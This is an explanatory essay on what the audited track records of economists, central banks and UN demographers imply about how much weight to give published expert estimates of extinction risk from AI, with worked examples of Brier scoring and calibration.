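# What the track records of expert forecasters imply for estimates of AI risk

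## What AI risk surveys report, and how forecasts are scored

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, or a comparably bad and lasting outcome, by some date. AI researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have published estimates ranging from below 1% to above 50%. Nobody can yet check these estimates, because the outcome lies in the future and has no precedent. But experts in AI and other fields have made many forecasts that have since come due, and researchers have compared them with what happened. An audit is a systematic comparison of this kind, made under rules for choosing and judging the forecasts. Audits provide indirect evidence about AI risk by showing how accurate experts have been on questions with known answers, and in which direction they tended to err.

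### The survey figures

The best-known AI risk estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). The 2023 round is the largest, with 2,778 respondents. The December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, drew over 1,000 researchers with papers at top conferences (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

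For the 2023 round the organisers listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and heard back from 15%, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out. Nearly all respondents estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

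| Event whose probability respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

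Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more on the three extinction questions, depending on the wording, and 38% did so on the general question. AI Impacts had also asked two of the extinction questions in 2022, with about 150 respondents each, and the medians were the same in both years.

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. On the first question the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean. News stories mostly reported the median, as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The median describes only the middle respondent in a very wide spread, and reports of "5%" and "16%" may both come from the same data. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Respondents gave a higher median for extinction through loss of control of AI than for extinction from AI by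 any route, although the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more likely.

Critics have also questioned who answered and what they were asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that the questions approach the subject from the standpoint of existential risk; the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Having too many respondents who expect powerful AI would probably make it seem closer, but could raise or lower the risk estimate. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, but their opinions differed little: 59% of them gave a probability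 of 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of all respondents. Among people with twenty or more years in their field, the share was 48%. These figures don't show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond, although the payment gave unworried researchers a reason to respond too.

A sampled survey at least starts from a list drawn up without regard to anyone's views, but the researchers who published their own estimates in autumn 2026 selected themselves. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A safety researcher at Anthropic gave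 a figure of more than 10% within ten years, in a post covered by Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Self-selection can make a large difference to survey results, because people who attend an event about a danger are not a representative sample of the people who know about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject, with a question adapted from the first one in the table. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. Some of the gap from the researchers' 5% may have other causes, since the audience chose among bands instead of typing a number, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

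Surveys of other groups often ask about different events, so their numbers are hard to compare with these. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people about AI and national security, and its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. Ten million deaths would fall far short of extinction. Other surveys record policy preferences rather than forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. That preference may well reflect a belief about risk, but nobody can convert it into a probability or check its accuracy against later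 events.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to all such estimates of AI risk. In her view, a personal figure such as 10% sounds scientific and so gives authority to a claim that has no data behind it. She is right that there is no direct data, since no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. But this doesn't show that the people who state such figures are poor judges of likelihood. Researchers can test that separately on resolved questions, meaning forecasting questions whose answers are now known.

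### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a forecast of 10% is compatible with the event either happening or not. A series of forecasts provides more evidence, and it can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about 20% of the events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

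The usual summary of the two is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each question one takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. One then squares the gaps and averages them:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

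Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 10% chance, and two of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the events occurred, but shows no discrimination, because the two events that happened got the same probability as the eighteen that did not. The two events contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each to the Brier score and the other eighteen contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each, so the score is (1.62 + 0.18)/20 = 0.09. A second forecaster, who also expects about two events, gives 80% to each of the two that happen and 2% to each of the rest. This forecaster's score is (2 × 0.04 + 18 × 0.0004)/20, or about 0.004, which is lower because the forecasts distinguished the events that happened from those that did not.

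Discrimination alone is not enough either. Someone who gave 60% to the two events that happened and 40% to the eighteen that didn't would have separated the two groups perfectly but still scored 0.16, worse than the forecaster who said 10% every time, because 40% was much too high for the eighteen.

The Brier score is suitable for testing people who might shade their answers, because forecasters can expect their best score when they state what they really believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, their expected score, by their own estimate, is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Counting a forecast as correct whenever it fell on the right side of 50% is not proper, since it treats 51% and 99% alike.

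The Brier score only slightly penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities, which matters a good deal for AI risk. If the true probability of a disaster is 5%, a forecaster who says 0.5% can expect a score only (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002, worse than one who says 5%, even though their estimates differ tenfold. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists and generalist forecasters differed by nearly as large a factor on the probability of extinction. Some auditors therefore prefer a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an event happens, the penalty under this rule grows without limit as the probability the forecaster gave it approaches zero.

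No scoring formula can make up for having too few cases. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty independent events a 10% chance, and two of them happen. This matches the forecast exactly, but it is weak evidence that 10% was right. Exactly two events would happen 29% of the time if the true chance of each were 10%, 19% of the time if it were 5%, and 14% of the time if it were 20%. Twenty cases therefore cannot settle whether the forecaster should have said 5% or 20% instead. For probabilities near 1%, a convincing test of calibration takes hundreds of cases.

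### Ranges and baselines

Many experts forecast quantities instead of events: next year's growth, the population in 2050, the year in which a machine will pass some test. When they attach ranges to their forecasts, auditors can check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside those ranges. A forecaster's 90% ranges should contain the outcome nine times in ten. If they contain it only five times in ten, the forecaster is showing overprecision, which means stating ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme. Auditors also look at the width of the ranges, because anyone can get good coverage with ranges too wide to be useful, and at whether outcomes miss the ranges on the high or low side. Misses spread evenly above and below suggest too much confidence. If nearly all the misses fall on one side, the forecaster is biased in one direction, and a reader can partly correct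 for this by shifting the next forecast toward the side where the misses fell.

Scores mean little without a comparison, because some questions are easier than others. A Brier score of 0.20 shows some skill on events that happen half the time, but it is poor on events that happen 2% of the time, because someone who knew only that frequency could answer 2% every time and score about 0.02. Auditors therefore compare experts with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat, such as predicting no change or predicting that the trend will continue. In the worked example, the obvious baseline is to answer 10% to every question. The first forecaster did this, and so added nothing by this measure. The second forecaster's score was about 95% lower than the baseline's.

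The 10% in that baseline is a base rate, meaning how often an event of a given kind has happened in a set of comparable cases. Forecasters have to choose that set, which is called the reference class. For a recession the choice is fairly easy, since past years in the same country will do. For extinction through AI, the dispute is over which class to use. New technologies have a base rate of zero for human extinction, while species that met a more capable competitor died out at a rate well above zero. Neither class is plainly the right one. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if an earlier technology had ended humanity, no one would be alive to record it.

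### What makes an audit sound

An audit requires forecasts that were written down before the outcome, in the forecaster's own terms, because memory and retelling are unreliable. The Anthropic researcher's post gave a chance of more than 10% "within the next decade", but a few lines after quoting it, Shendruk restates the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. This shortens the horizon from ten years to about four, so anyone who scored the restated version would be scoring a forecast the researcher didn't make.

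A forecast also needs clear rules for deciding what happened. A threshold of 10 million deaths by 2050 comes close because it has a number and a date, although people could still argue over whether AI was the cause. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" would be much harder to judge, and two of the three extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey have no deadline, so they could never resolve to "no" while people were still alive. Forecasts without numbers are even harder to score. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader may take that as 2% and another as 40%, and both could later think that events had proved Christiano right.

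Informal track records usually go wrong in how they select forecasts. People remember the expert who foresaw a crash and the one who declared a technology impossible a few years before it arrived. Someone who already knows the outcomes can pick such stories to support any conclusion about experts. A sound audit includes every forecast from a source fixed in advance, such as all the answers to a regular survey or all the projections an agency issued between two dates. Even then, it may contain fewer independent cases than it seems to, since fifty forecasts that all failed because of one pandemic are closer to one error than to fifty.

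The last requirement is a baseline chosen without knowledge of the results. An auditor who tries many simple rules and reports the one that did best in hindsight gives that rule an advantage no forecaster had at the time.

An expert's warning can also look wrong if it leads people to act and the danger passes, even though the forecast may have been reasonable when the expert made it. Unlike rainfall forecasts, forecasts of epidemics and wars have this problem, and an AI risk estimate that governments took seriously would too.

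### Weight, and the missing cases

The weight of an expert estimate is how far a reader should move toward it from a prior belief. Suppose a reader starts at 1% and a panel of experts says 10%. The reader would stay at 1% with no weight on the panel, move to 5.5% with half weight (a simple average), and move to 10% with full weight. For most kinds of expert, the reader could set the weight by checking how the same people had done on the same kind of question, as people do with local weather forecasts.

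No forecast of extinction from AI has yet been resolved, and waiting will provide very little direct evidence about which forecasters are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives to 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. This favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1, which should barely change anyone's view of either. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts. The weight given to a forecaster's estimate of AI risk must therefore be based on their record on other questions.

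Using experts' track records to judge their estimates of AI risk takes two steps, and people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about only one of them. The first is to establish how well experts did on questions that have resolved. The second is to judge whether that performance carries over to a question with a longer horizon, a rarer outcome and no past cases to learn from. Grace and colleagues openly address both. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research with no known unusual skill at forecasting, and they note that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly. They also argue that familiarity with the technology puts AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. These points are consistent, but the first two are reasons to give the respondents' estimates less weight, and the third is a reason to give them more. Their relative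 strength depends on how much knowing a subject has helped people forecast it.

No set of past forecasts resembles forecasts of AI risk in every respect. Enough forecasts about the next year or two have resolved to measure calibration with some confidence, but they concern a future much like the present. Forecasts that look decades ahead have a time horizon closer to that of AI risk, but far fewer of them have resolved.

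## Economists' forecasts of growth, inflation and recessions

Economists at banks, central banks and international organisations publish numerical forecasts on a fixed schedule, and statistical offices later publish the outcomes. Researchers can therefore score thousands of forecasts without selecting among them. Most of these forecasts look only one or two years ahead, but they cover many recessions, which are fairly rare and harmful events. Some also include the forecasters' stated confidence.

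### Recessions and missing warnings

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts of economic growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with what happened. It mainly used the consensus, which is the average forecast of the private-sector economists surveyed by the firm Consensus Economics. The firm collects forecasts for each year from January of the previous year through December of the year itself. The paper counted a year as a recession if the country's output fell over the year as a whole, and it counted a consensus forecast of negative growth as a warning. The data cover 1,306 country-years, of which 153 (12%) were recessions.

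| When economists made the forecast | Warning, recession | Warning, no recession | No warning, recession | No warning, no recession | Chance of recession after a warning | Chance of recession after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 148 | 1,145 | 38% | 11% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 139 | 1,135 | 44% | 11% |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 69 | 1,126 | 76% | 6% |
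| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 35 | 1,120 | 78% | 3% |

In April of the year before, the consensus forecast contained a warning for only 5 of the 153 recessions. Recessions followed 5 of the 13 warnings made at that stage, so a warning raised the chance of a recession from 12% to 38%, although with so few warnings the true figure could be anywhere from about 14% to 68%.

The absence of a warning was much less informative. A recession followed in 148 (11%) of the 1,293 cases in which the economists gave no warning. The base rate was 12%, so learning that they expected growth should have lowered an estimate of the chance of recession by less than one percentage point.

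The absence of a warning is reassuring only if experts usually give one when there is danger. In April of the year before, forecasters gave no warning ahead of 97% of recessions and 99% of other years, so the absence of a warning hardly distinguished recession years from the rest. By October of the year itself, they had failed to warn of only 23% of recessions, and the chance of a recession when they gave no warning was down to 3%, but nine months of the year had already passed.

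The table records forecasts of growth, not probabilities of recession, so it doesn't show that economists thought a recession impossible. An economist who sees a 30% chance of a recession will normally still forecast positive growth, and the table counts that as not predicting a recession. But an economist who saw an unusually high risk should at least have forecast slower growth than usual. Early in the year before a recession, forecasts were instead very close to the average for all years, which was about 3% in advanced economies and 4.5% in emerging ones. In April of that year, they were too high by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

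Forty of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, after the global financial crisis, so the recessions are also not all independent tests. But the result doesn't depend on that crisis. The data include 70 recessions between 1992 and 2007, and the consensus forecasts from April of the year before each one contained no warning of it.

An and colleagues ran the same comparison on forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had failed to predict 147 of the recessions by April of the year before. The errors of the IMF and the private economists were correlated above 0.9, so hearing both groups predict growth provided little more evidence than hearing only one.

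A lack of warnings from AI specialists is reassuring only if specialists usually foresee disasters and say so. Economists mostly did not predict recessions a year or more ahead. But the AI researchers who answer surveys do give a probability of extinction, with a median estimate of 5%.

### Slow revisions and missed booms

Economists noticed that something was going wrong before most recessions, but they cut their growth forecasts by too little. Between April and October of the year before the recession, they lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, and over the next six months they did so in 147. The average error was still 4.8 percentage points in the first October, 2.0 points the following April and 0.4 points the October after that. In January 2008, the consensus forecast was that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009. Economists then lowered that forecast in small steps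 to a fall of about 3%.

Repeated small revisions in the same direction are a sign that forecasters are using information inefficiently. If an economist can tell in April that another cut to the forecast is likely by October, the economist should make that cut in April. Revisions by forecasters who use all their information should be unpredictable, but An and colleagues found that revisions were predictable. Across all years, when the consensus moved by one point between October and April, it typically moved by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the next October. The IMF's forecasts moved by another 0.21 points. In recession years economists revised much faster and the pattern was no longer clear, but they still caught up too late. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, also found that individual American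 forecasters were too attached to their earlier beliefs at every horizon.

An and colleagues discuss two main explanations for the missed recessions. Economists may lack the information to predict them, because data arrive late, because their models rarely generate large swings, or because the events that set off recessions are unpredictable. Economists may also lack the incentive to predict them, because wrongly predicting a recession can hurt an economist's reputation more than correctly predicting one helps it. They also mention an older idea from the economist William Nordhaus, that people are slow to accept news, whether it is good or bad.

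Forecasts of booms help to separate these explanations. An and colleagues identified 175 booms, defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Economists missed those too, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. Fear of wrongly announcing a recession can't explain this, so An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information as the cause. The argument is suggestive at best, since economists who dislike standing out from their colleagues would avoid both very high and very low forecasts. An and colleagues also left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, in case those had been especially hard to foresee, and the results hardly changed.

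Which explanation is right affects what to expect from experts on other subjects. An anonymous survey might have revealed what economists really thought if they saw recessions coming but kept quiet to protect their reputations, but it couldn't have helped if they lacked the information. Their forecasts also stayed too close to normal conditions, missing booms as well as recessions, so excessive optimism alone doesn't explain their errors.

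### How sure the forecasters were

An economist whose central forecast is wrong may still have given a sensible range around it. Researchers can check this for the United States using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs every quarter. Forecasters give a single figure and also spread 100% probability across preset ranges of inflation or growth, known as bins. In May 2024, for example, they put 40% on average on the bin from 2.5% to 2.9% for that year's core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices.

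Campbell and Moore, of the University of California, Berkeley, examined 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. Confidence here is the probability a forecaster gave to their favoured bin, or range of outcomes, and a forecast was correct if the outcome fell in that bin. For example, a forecaster might put 55% on inflation of 2.5% to 2.9%, 25% on the bin below and 20% on the bin above. If inflation turns out to be 3.1%, the forecast counts as wrong, even though the forecaster gave the true bin a 20% chance.

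The forecasters were overconfident. Being right 23% of the time is not bad in itself, because the bins are narrow and there are several to choose from, but they were 53% confident on average. If they had put 53% on their favoured bin every time, their Brier score for those bins would have been about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Always saying 23% would have scored about 0.18. Even when they were 100% confident, they were wrong about a third of the time, and the logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty for each of those errors.

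Campbell and Moore explored half of the data first and prioritised results that also held in the other half, which makes a chance finding less likely. They found little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). The overprecision therefore had no consistent direction. Some of the overprecision may come from the survey form, because a forecaster who habitually fills in four or five bins will seem more certain whenever the organisers make the bins narrower.

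Studies in which forecasters give ranges don't have this problem, and they have also found overprecision. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from financial executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. These executives don't forecast markets for a living, so they are a weaker comparison for professional economists. But those who were too sure about the stock market also tended to be too sure about their own firms' prospects, a subject they knew far better.

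Overprecision among professional economists seems to depend on how far ahead they are forecasting. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) describes a test of this by Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two co-authors. They used answers to the Philadelphia survey from 1982 to 2022 to estimate the variance of each forecaster's probabilities, which measures how spread out they were. They then divided the squared forecast error by that variance. The ratio should average one if forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly.

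Between one and two years ahead, the ratio of squared errors to stated variance was between two and four for both growth and inflation. If errors follow a normal distribution, a forecaster's 90% range extends 1.645 stated standard deviations on either side of the forecast. When the squared errors are twice the stated variance, the true standard deviation is √2 times the stated one, and the range contains the outcome only 76% of the time. When they are four times the stated variance, the figure falls to 59%. Extreme outcomes are affected more: an outcome in one tail to which the forecaster gave a 1% chance would really have a chance of about 5% to 12%. These last figures apply only to growth and inflation, not to estimates of extinction from AI.

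For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, meaning the economists were slightly more accurate than they thought. This seems to conflict with the large overprecision that Campbell and Moore found, but their measure counts a narrow miss as a complete failure, while Del Negro's accounts for the size of the error.

The estimates at longer horizons are very uncertain. For growth, the ratio was clearly above one only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the 90% intervals included one at every horizon, so those data are compatible with no overconfidence. The general pattern remained when the researchers left out the pandemic, but the amount of overconfidence changed. That amount also depended a good deal on the statistical method used to convert binned answers into a variance. The direction of the result is therefore better established than its size, and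 the results don't cover forecasts more than two years ahead.

### The inflation surge after 2021

The rise in prices after the COVID-19 pandemic severely tested central banks' forecasts. The Bank of England audited its own forecasts in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), after Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had reviewed its methods. The Bank's typical error for inflation one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4% at the end of that year. It peaked at 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter.

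Much of this error came from events that economists could hardly have predicted. When the Bank's staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that followed, the 8.2-point error shrank by about half. They attributed most of the rest to other global prices. But the Bank's forecasts stayed too low after the peak. Its two-year forecasts from August 2021 onwards underestimated inflation by nearly 2 points on average, and energy prices explain little of that, since wholesale prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed.

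Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, blame slow reactions as well as unpredictable shocks. They point out that a series of large errors in the same direction is informative, and they show how forecasters could have used it to estimate the new trend. Their criticism is consistent with the slow revisions that An and colleagues found before recessions. However, they demonstrated their method on an episode whose outcome they already knew, so it still needs to be tested on a future one.

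The Bank compared its forecasts with several alternatives, including a simple statistical rule that predicts each quantity from its own past values. For inflation, the rule's typical error was about 20% larger than the Bank's one year ahead, but the rule did as well as the Bank two and three years ahead. Growth forecasts followed the same pattern. The average outside forecaster was about as accurate as the Bank. The Bank concludes that no readily available alternative would have systematically beaten it, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) similarly found its inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks. Both are fair defences of the Bank. For deciding how much weight to give experts, the relevant result is that expertise improved forecasts of inflation and growth one year ahead and added almost nothing at two years. Unemployment was an exception, with the Bank doing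 worse than the rule at one year and better after that.

The audit also shows that correcting for a past bias is risky. Before the pandemic, the Bank's forecasts of wage growth one year ahead were too high by an average of 0.5 points. A reader who adjusted later forecasts downward to correct for this would have made them worse, because in 2022–25 they were too low by 2.7 points. The Bank's inflation forecasts had almost no bias in 2015–19, so a reader could not have predicted the later errors from them. Only the unemployment forecasts were wrong in the same direction in both periods, and they were too high.

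### The American recession expected in 2023

In late 2022 many economists predicted a recession in the United States that did not come. They expected the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases to cause high unemployment, as had happened in the 1970s. In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 100% (Axios, *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy*, 2023). In a December poll by the National Association for Business Economics, 58% of economists put the chance of a recession in 2023 above 50% (Fortune, 2023). The consensus probability of a recession stayed at 65% for most of 2023 (Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz, *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed*, 2023).

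The consensus of a panel of forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 0.3% in 2023, and even the ten highest forecasts averaged only 1.3%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Professional forecasters' outlook for 2023 and caveats based on past performance* (2023). The economy grew by 3.1% over the year, according to *Economists Predicted a Recession. So Far They've Been Wrong*. The Bank of England made a similar mistake at about the same time, when it forecast a prolonged downturn in Britain that did not happen.

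Predicting a recession that did not come was an unusual error for economists. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told The Ringer in August 2023 that forecasters "basically never forecast a recession". One false alarm does not outweigh the 148 recessions that the consensus missed a year or more ahead, and a 65% forecast implies no recession about a third of the time. The outcome disproved only the 100% forecast. But the episode shows that experts who usually miss a danger can also overestimate it, even when they widely agree.

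This false alarm would not appear in a table like the one An and colleagues compiled. Most of the economists in the December poll thought a recession more likely than not, but the consensus forecast of 0.3% was above zero, so it was not a warning under An and colleagues' rule. Their counts therefore leave out some false alarms that economists expressed as probabilities.

The earlier record would still have been a useful guide in 2022. When the consensus forecast in October was that output would shrink the next year, a recession followed 44% of the time. The comparison is rough, because An and colleagues counted a recession only when output fell over a whole calendar year, while a recession in the usual American sense can be shorter. But a reader who started from that record would have taken the warnings seriously and put the chance of a recession nearer to 40% than to 65% or 100%.

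## Demographers' population projections

Economists rarely forecast more than three years ahead, but demographers project populations several decades into the future. The United Nations (UN) has done so since 1951, and many of the dates it projected for have passed. Its projections are among the few expert forecasts that have been tested over horizons as long as those in many AI risk estimates.

### How a projection works

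*How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman, 1998) describes the UN's method. Demographers start with a country's current population, divided by sex and five-year age group. They use assumed death rates to calculate how many people in each group will survive the next five years, and they move the survivors into the next group up. They use assumed birth rates to calculate the new youngest group, then add net migration (arrivals minus departures). They repeat these steps for each later five-year period, and add up the countries to get the world projection.

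Population totals are fairly easy to predict this way for about a generation, because populations turn over slowly. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the US National Research Council's audit of past projections, points out that most people alive at one date are still alive three or four decades later.

Suppose a demographer sets birth rates 10% too high and gets everything else right. After 25 years the projection contains 10% too many people under 25, but the right number of older people. If the under-25s really make up 40% of the population, the projected total is only 4% too high. After that the error grows faster, because the extra children in the projection begin to have children. Once the number of mothers and the birth rate are both 10% too high, the number of births is 21% too high. The National Research Council accordingly says that uncertainty compounds very little over the first 25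 years or so, and that some demographers would not forecast beyond about 30 years.

### Errors for the world and for single countries

The audit compared UN forecasts of the world population in 2000 with the UN's later estimate of 6.06 billion. Forecasts made from 1958 onwards were off by 2.8% on average. It also checked UN and World Bank projections for single countries, which were much less accurate.

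| Forecast | Years ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| World population in 2000, made in 1958 | 42 | 3.6% too high |
| World population in 2000, made in 1968 | 32 | 7% too high |
| World population in 2000, made in 1996 | 4 | 1% too high |
| Single countries, average | 5 | 4.8% in either direction |
| Single countries, average | 30 | 17% in either direction |
| Countries with under 1 million people, average | 20 | 19% in either direction |
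| Countries with 100 million people or more, average | 20 | 4% in either direction |

A few very bad projections raise the country averages. The median error was about 2% at five years and rose by about 2 percentage points with each further five years, which implies about 12% at 30 years.

The world forecasts also beat a simple baseline. The population grew from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 4.4 billion in 1980, or 1.9% a year. Continuing that rate to 2000 gives 6.45 billion people, about 6% too many. Apart from the 1968 forecast, every UN forecast in the audit was within 4% of the actual figure.

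Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) checks projections made since 1968 for dates up to 2020 against the latest estimates. Most were within 1% to 2%, and none was off by more than 5%. The 7% error of the 1968 forecast does not appear in these results, probably in part because the UN has since revised its estimate for 2000.

The starting dates of these audits matter, because older forecasts were worse. According to Our World in Data, projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10%. The UN's first two forecasts started from too small a population, partly because they left out about 100 million people in China whom the 1953 census then counted. In 1944 Frank Notestein, who later became the first director of the UN Population Division, advised planners to assume at least 3 billion people by 2000. The actual number was 6 billion.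 Buettner (2020), in *World Population Prospects*, calls this a spectacular failure, although 6 billion is consistent with "at least 3 billion".

### Why the world total is more accurate

Population projections are more accurate for the world than for single countries, partly because of migration. Demographers correctly predicted even the direction of a country's net migration only 60% of the time, but migration cannot change the world total. Projections are also most accurate for the largest countries, where most of the world's people live.

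The rest comes from errors that cancel when the countries are added up. In a 1972 forecast for 2000, the country projections were off by 18% on average, ignoring direction, but only 8% too high on average when overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Overestimates therefore contributed 13 points to the average error and underestimates contributed 5. Adding up the countries cannot remove an error that most of them share, and every UN forecast of the world population in 2000 was too high, largely because fertility in several countries fell faster than demographers expected.

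An accurate total can also hide large errors about particular ages. UN projections for Europe and Northern America 15 years ahead were 12% too high for children under five and 12% too low for people aged 80 or over. For ages 15 to 64, the errors for major world regions were no more than 2%, because those people were already alive when demographers made the projections and few were old enough to be at high risk of dying. Keilman reports that forecasts for industrialised countries overestimated the number of under-fives by up to 30% after 15 years, and judges that these forecasts were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years.

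Poor data about the present caused much of the error at short horizons. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people where demographers had expected 123 million. Across all countries, the average projection was already about 3% wrong on its starting date. Better censuses have reduced this problem, which explains part of the improvement in UN forecasts since the 1950s. More sophisticated methods seem to have helped less. Keilman cites studies of several countries that found only a weak link between a method's sophistication and its accuracy.

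### Missed turns in births and deaths

Notestein's 1944 paper described some countries, where birth rates were already low, as being in "incipient decline". The baby boom followed, and fertility in Northern America was 3.3 children per woman in the early 1950s. Demographers then failed to foresee the end of the boom. Birth rates in Europe and Northern America fell sharply from about 1965, and by the late 1970s Northern American fertility was down to 1.8. The UN's 1965 forecast for Europe overestimated annual births by 3 per 1,000 people, and its 1970 forecast, made when the fall was under way, still overestimated them by 2.

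The UN overestimated death rates as well as births. Its projected world death rate was too high in all ten forecasts for which Keilman could check it. In both cases, demographers assumed too little change, much as economists kept their growth forecasts too close to normal before recessions and booms.

The UN's projections first underestimated and then overestimated how much the AIDS epidemic would reduce life expectancy. In 1992 the UN projected a life expectancy of 57.3 years for Zimbabwe in the early 2000s. Its 2002 revision lowered the figure to 33.1 years, and its 2019 revision, which used better data, raised it to 43.7. Buettner attributes the swing to how little evidence demographers had at first about the spread of the virus. Experts who have just been surprised by a disaster may therefore overestimate how bad it will get.

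South Korea is the clearest recent case of falling births. The UN long assumed that fertility in low-fertility countries would eventually return to 2.1 children per woman, the level at which each generation replaces itself. South Korea's fertility was 1.1 in 2015–2020 and about 0.7 in 2023. At 1.1, each generation is about half as large as the one before, so annual births fall by nearly three-quarters in two generations. Yet the country still has about 52 million people, because most of those born when fertility was higher are still alive. A demographer could therefore have been badly wrong about South Korean births for decades and still have predicted the total population fairly accurately. The UN now projects about 22 million people by 2100, according to Population Connection, an American advocacy group.

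Similar errors have appeared in Latin America. Pielke's *Take the Under* quotes a Financial Times column by Burn-Murdoch, which reported that Colombia had 510,000 births in one year, about 30% fewer than the UN's estimate for that year. This was an error in the UN's estimate of current births rather than in a projection of future ones.

Burn-Murdoch advises readers to "probably err on the low side" of such estimates. The UN's record partly supports this, but its errors have not all been in the same direction. Its world forecasts from the early 1980s put birth rates slightly too low, and China had more births than the UN predicted in six successive forecasts.

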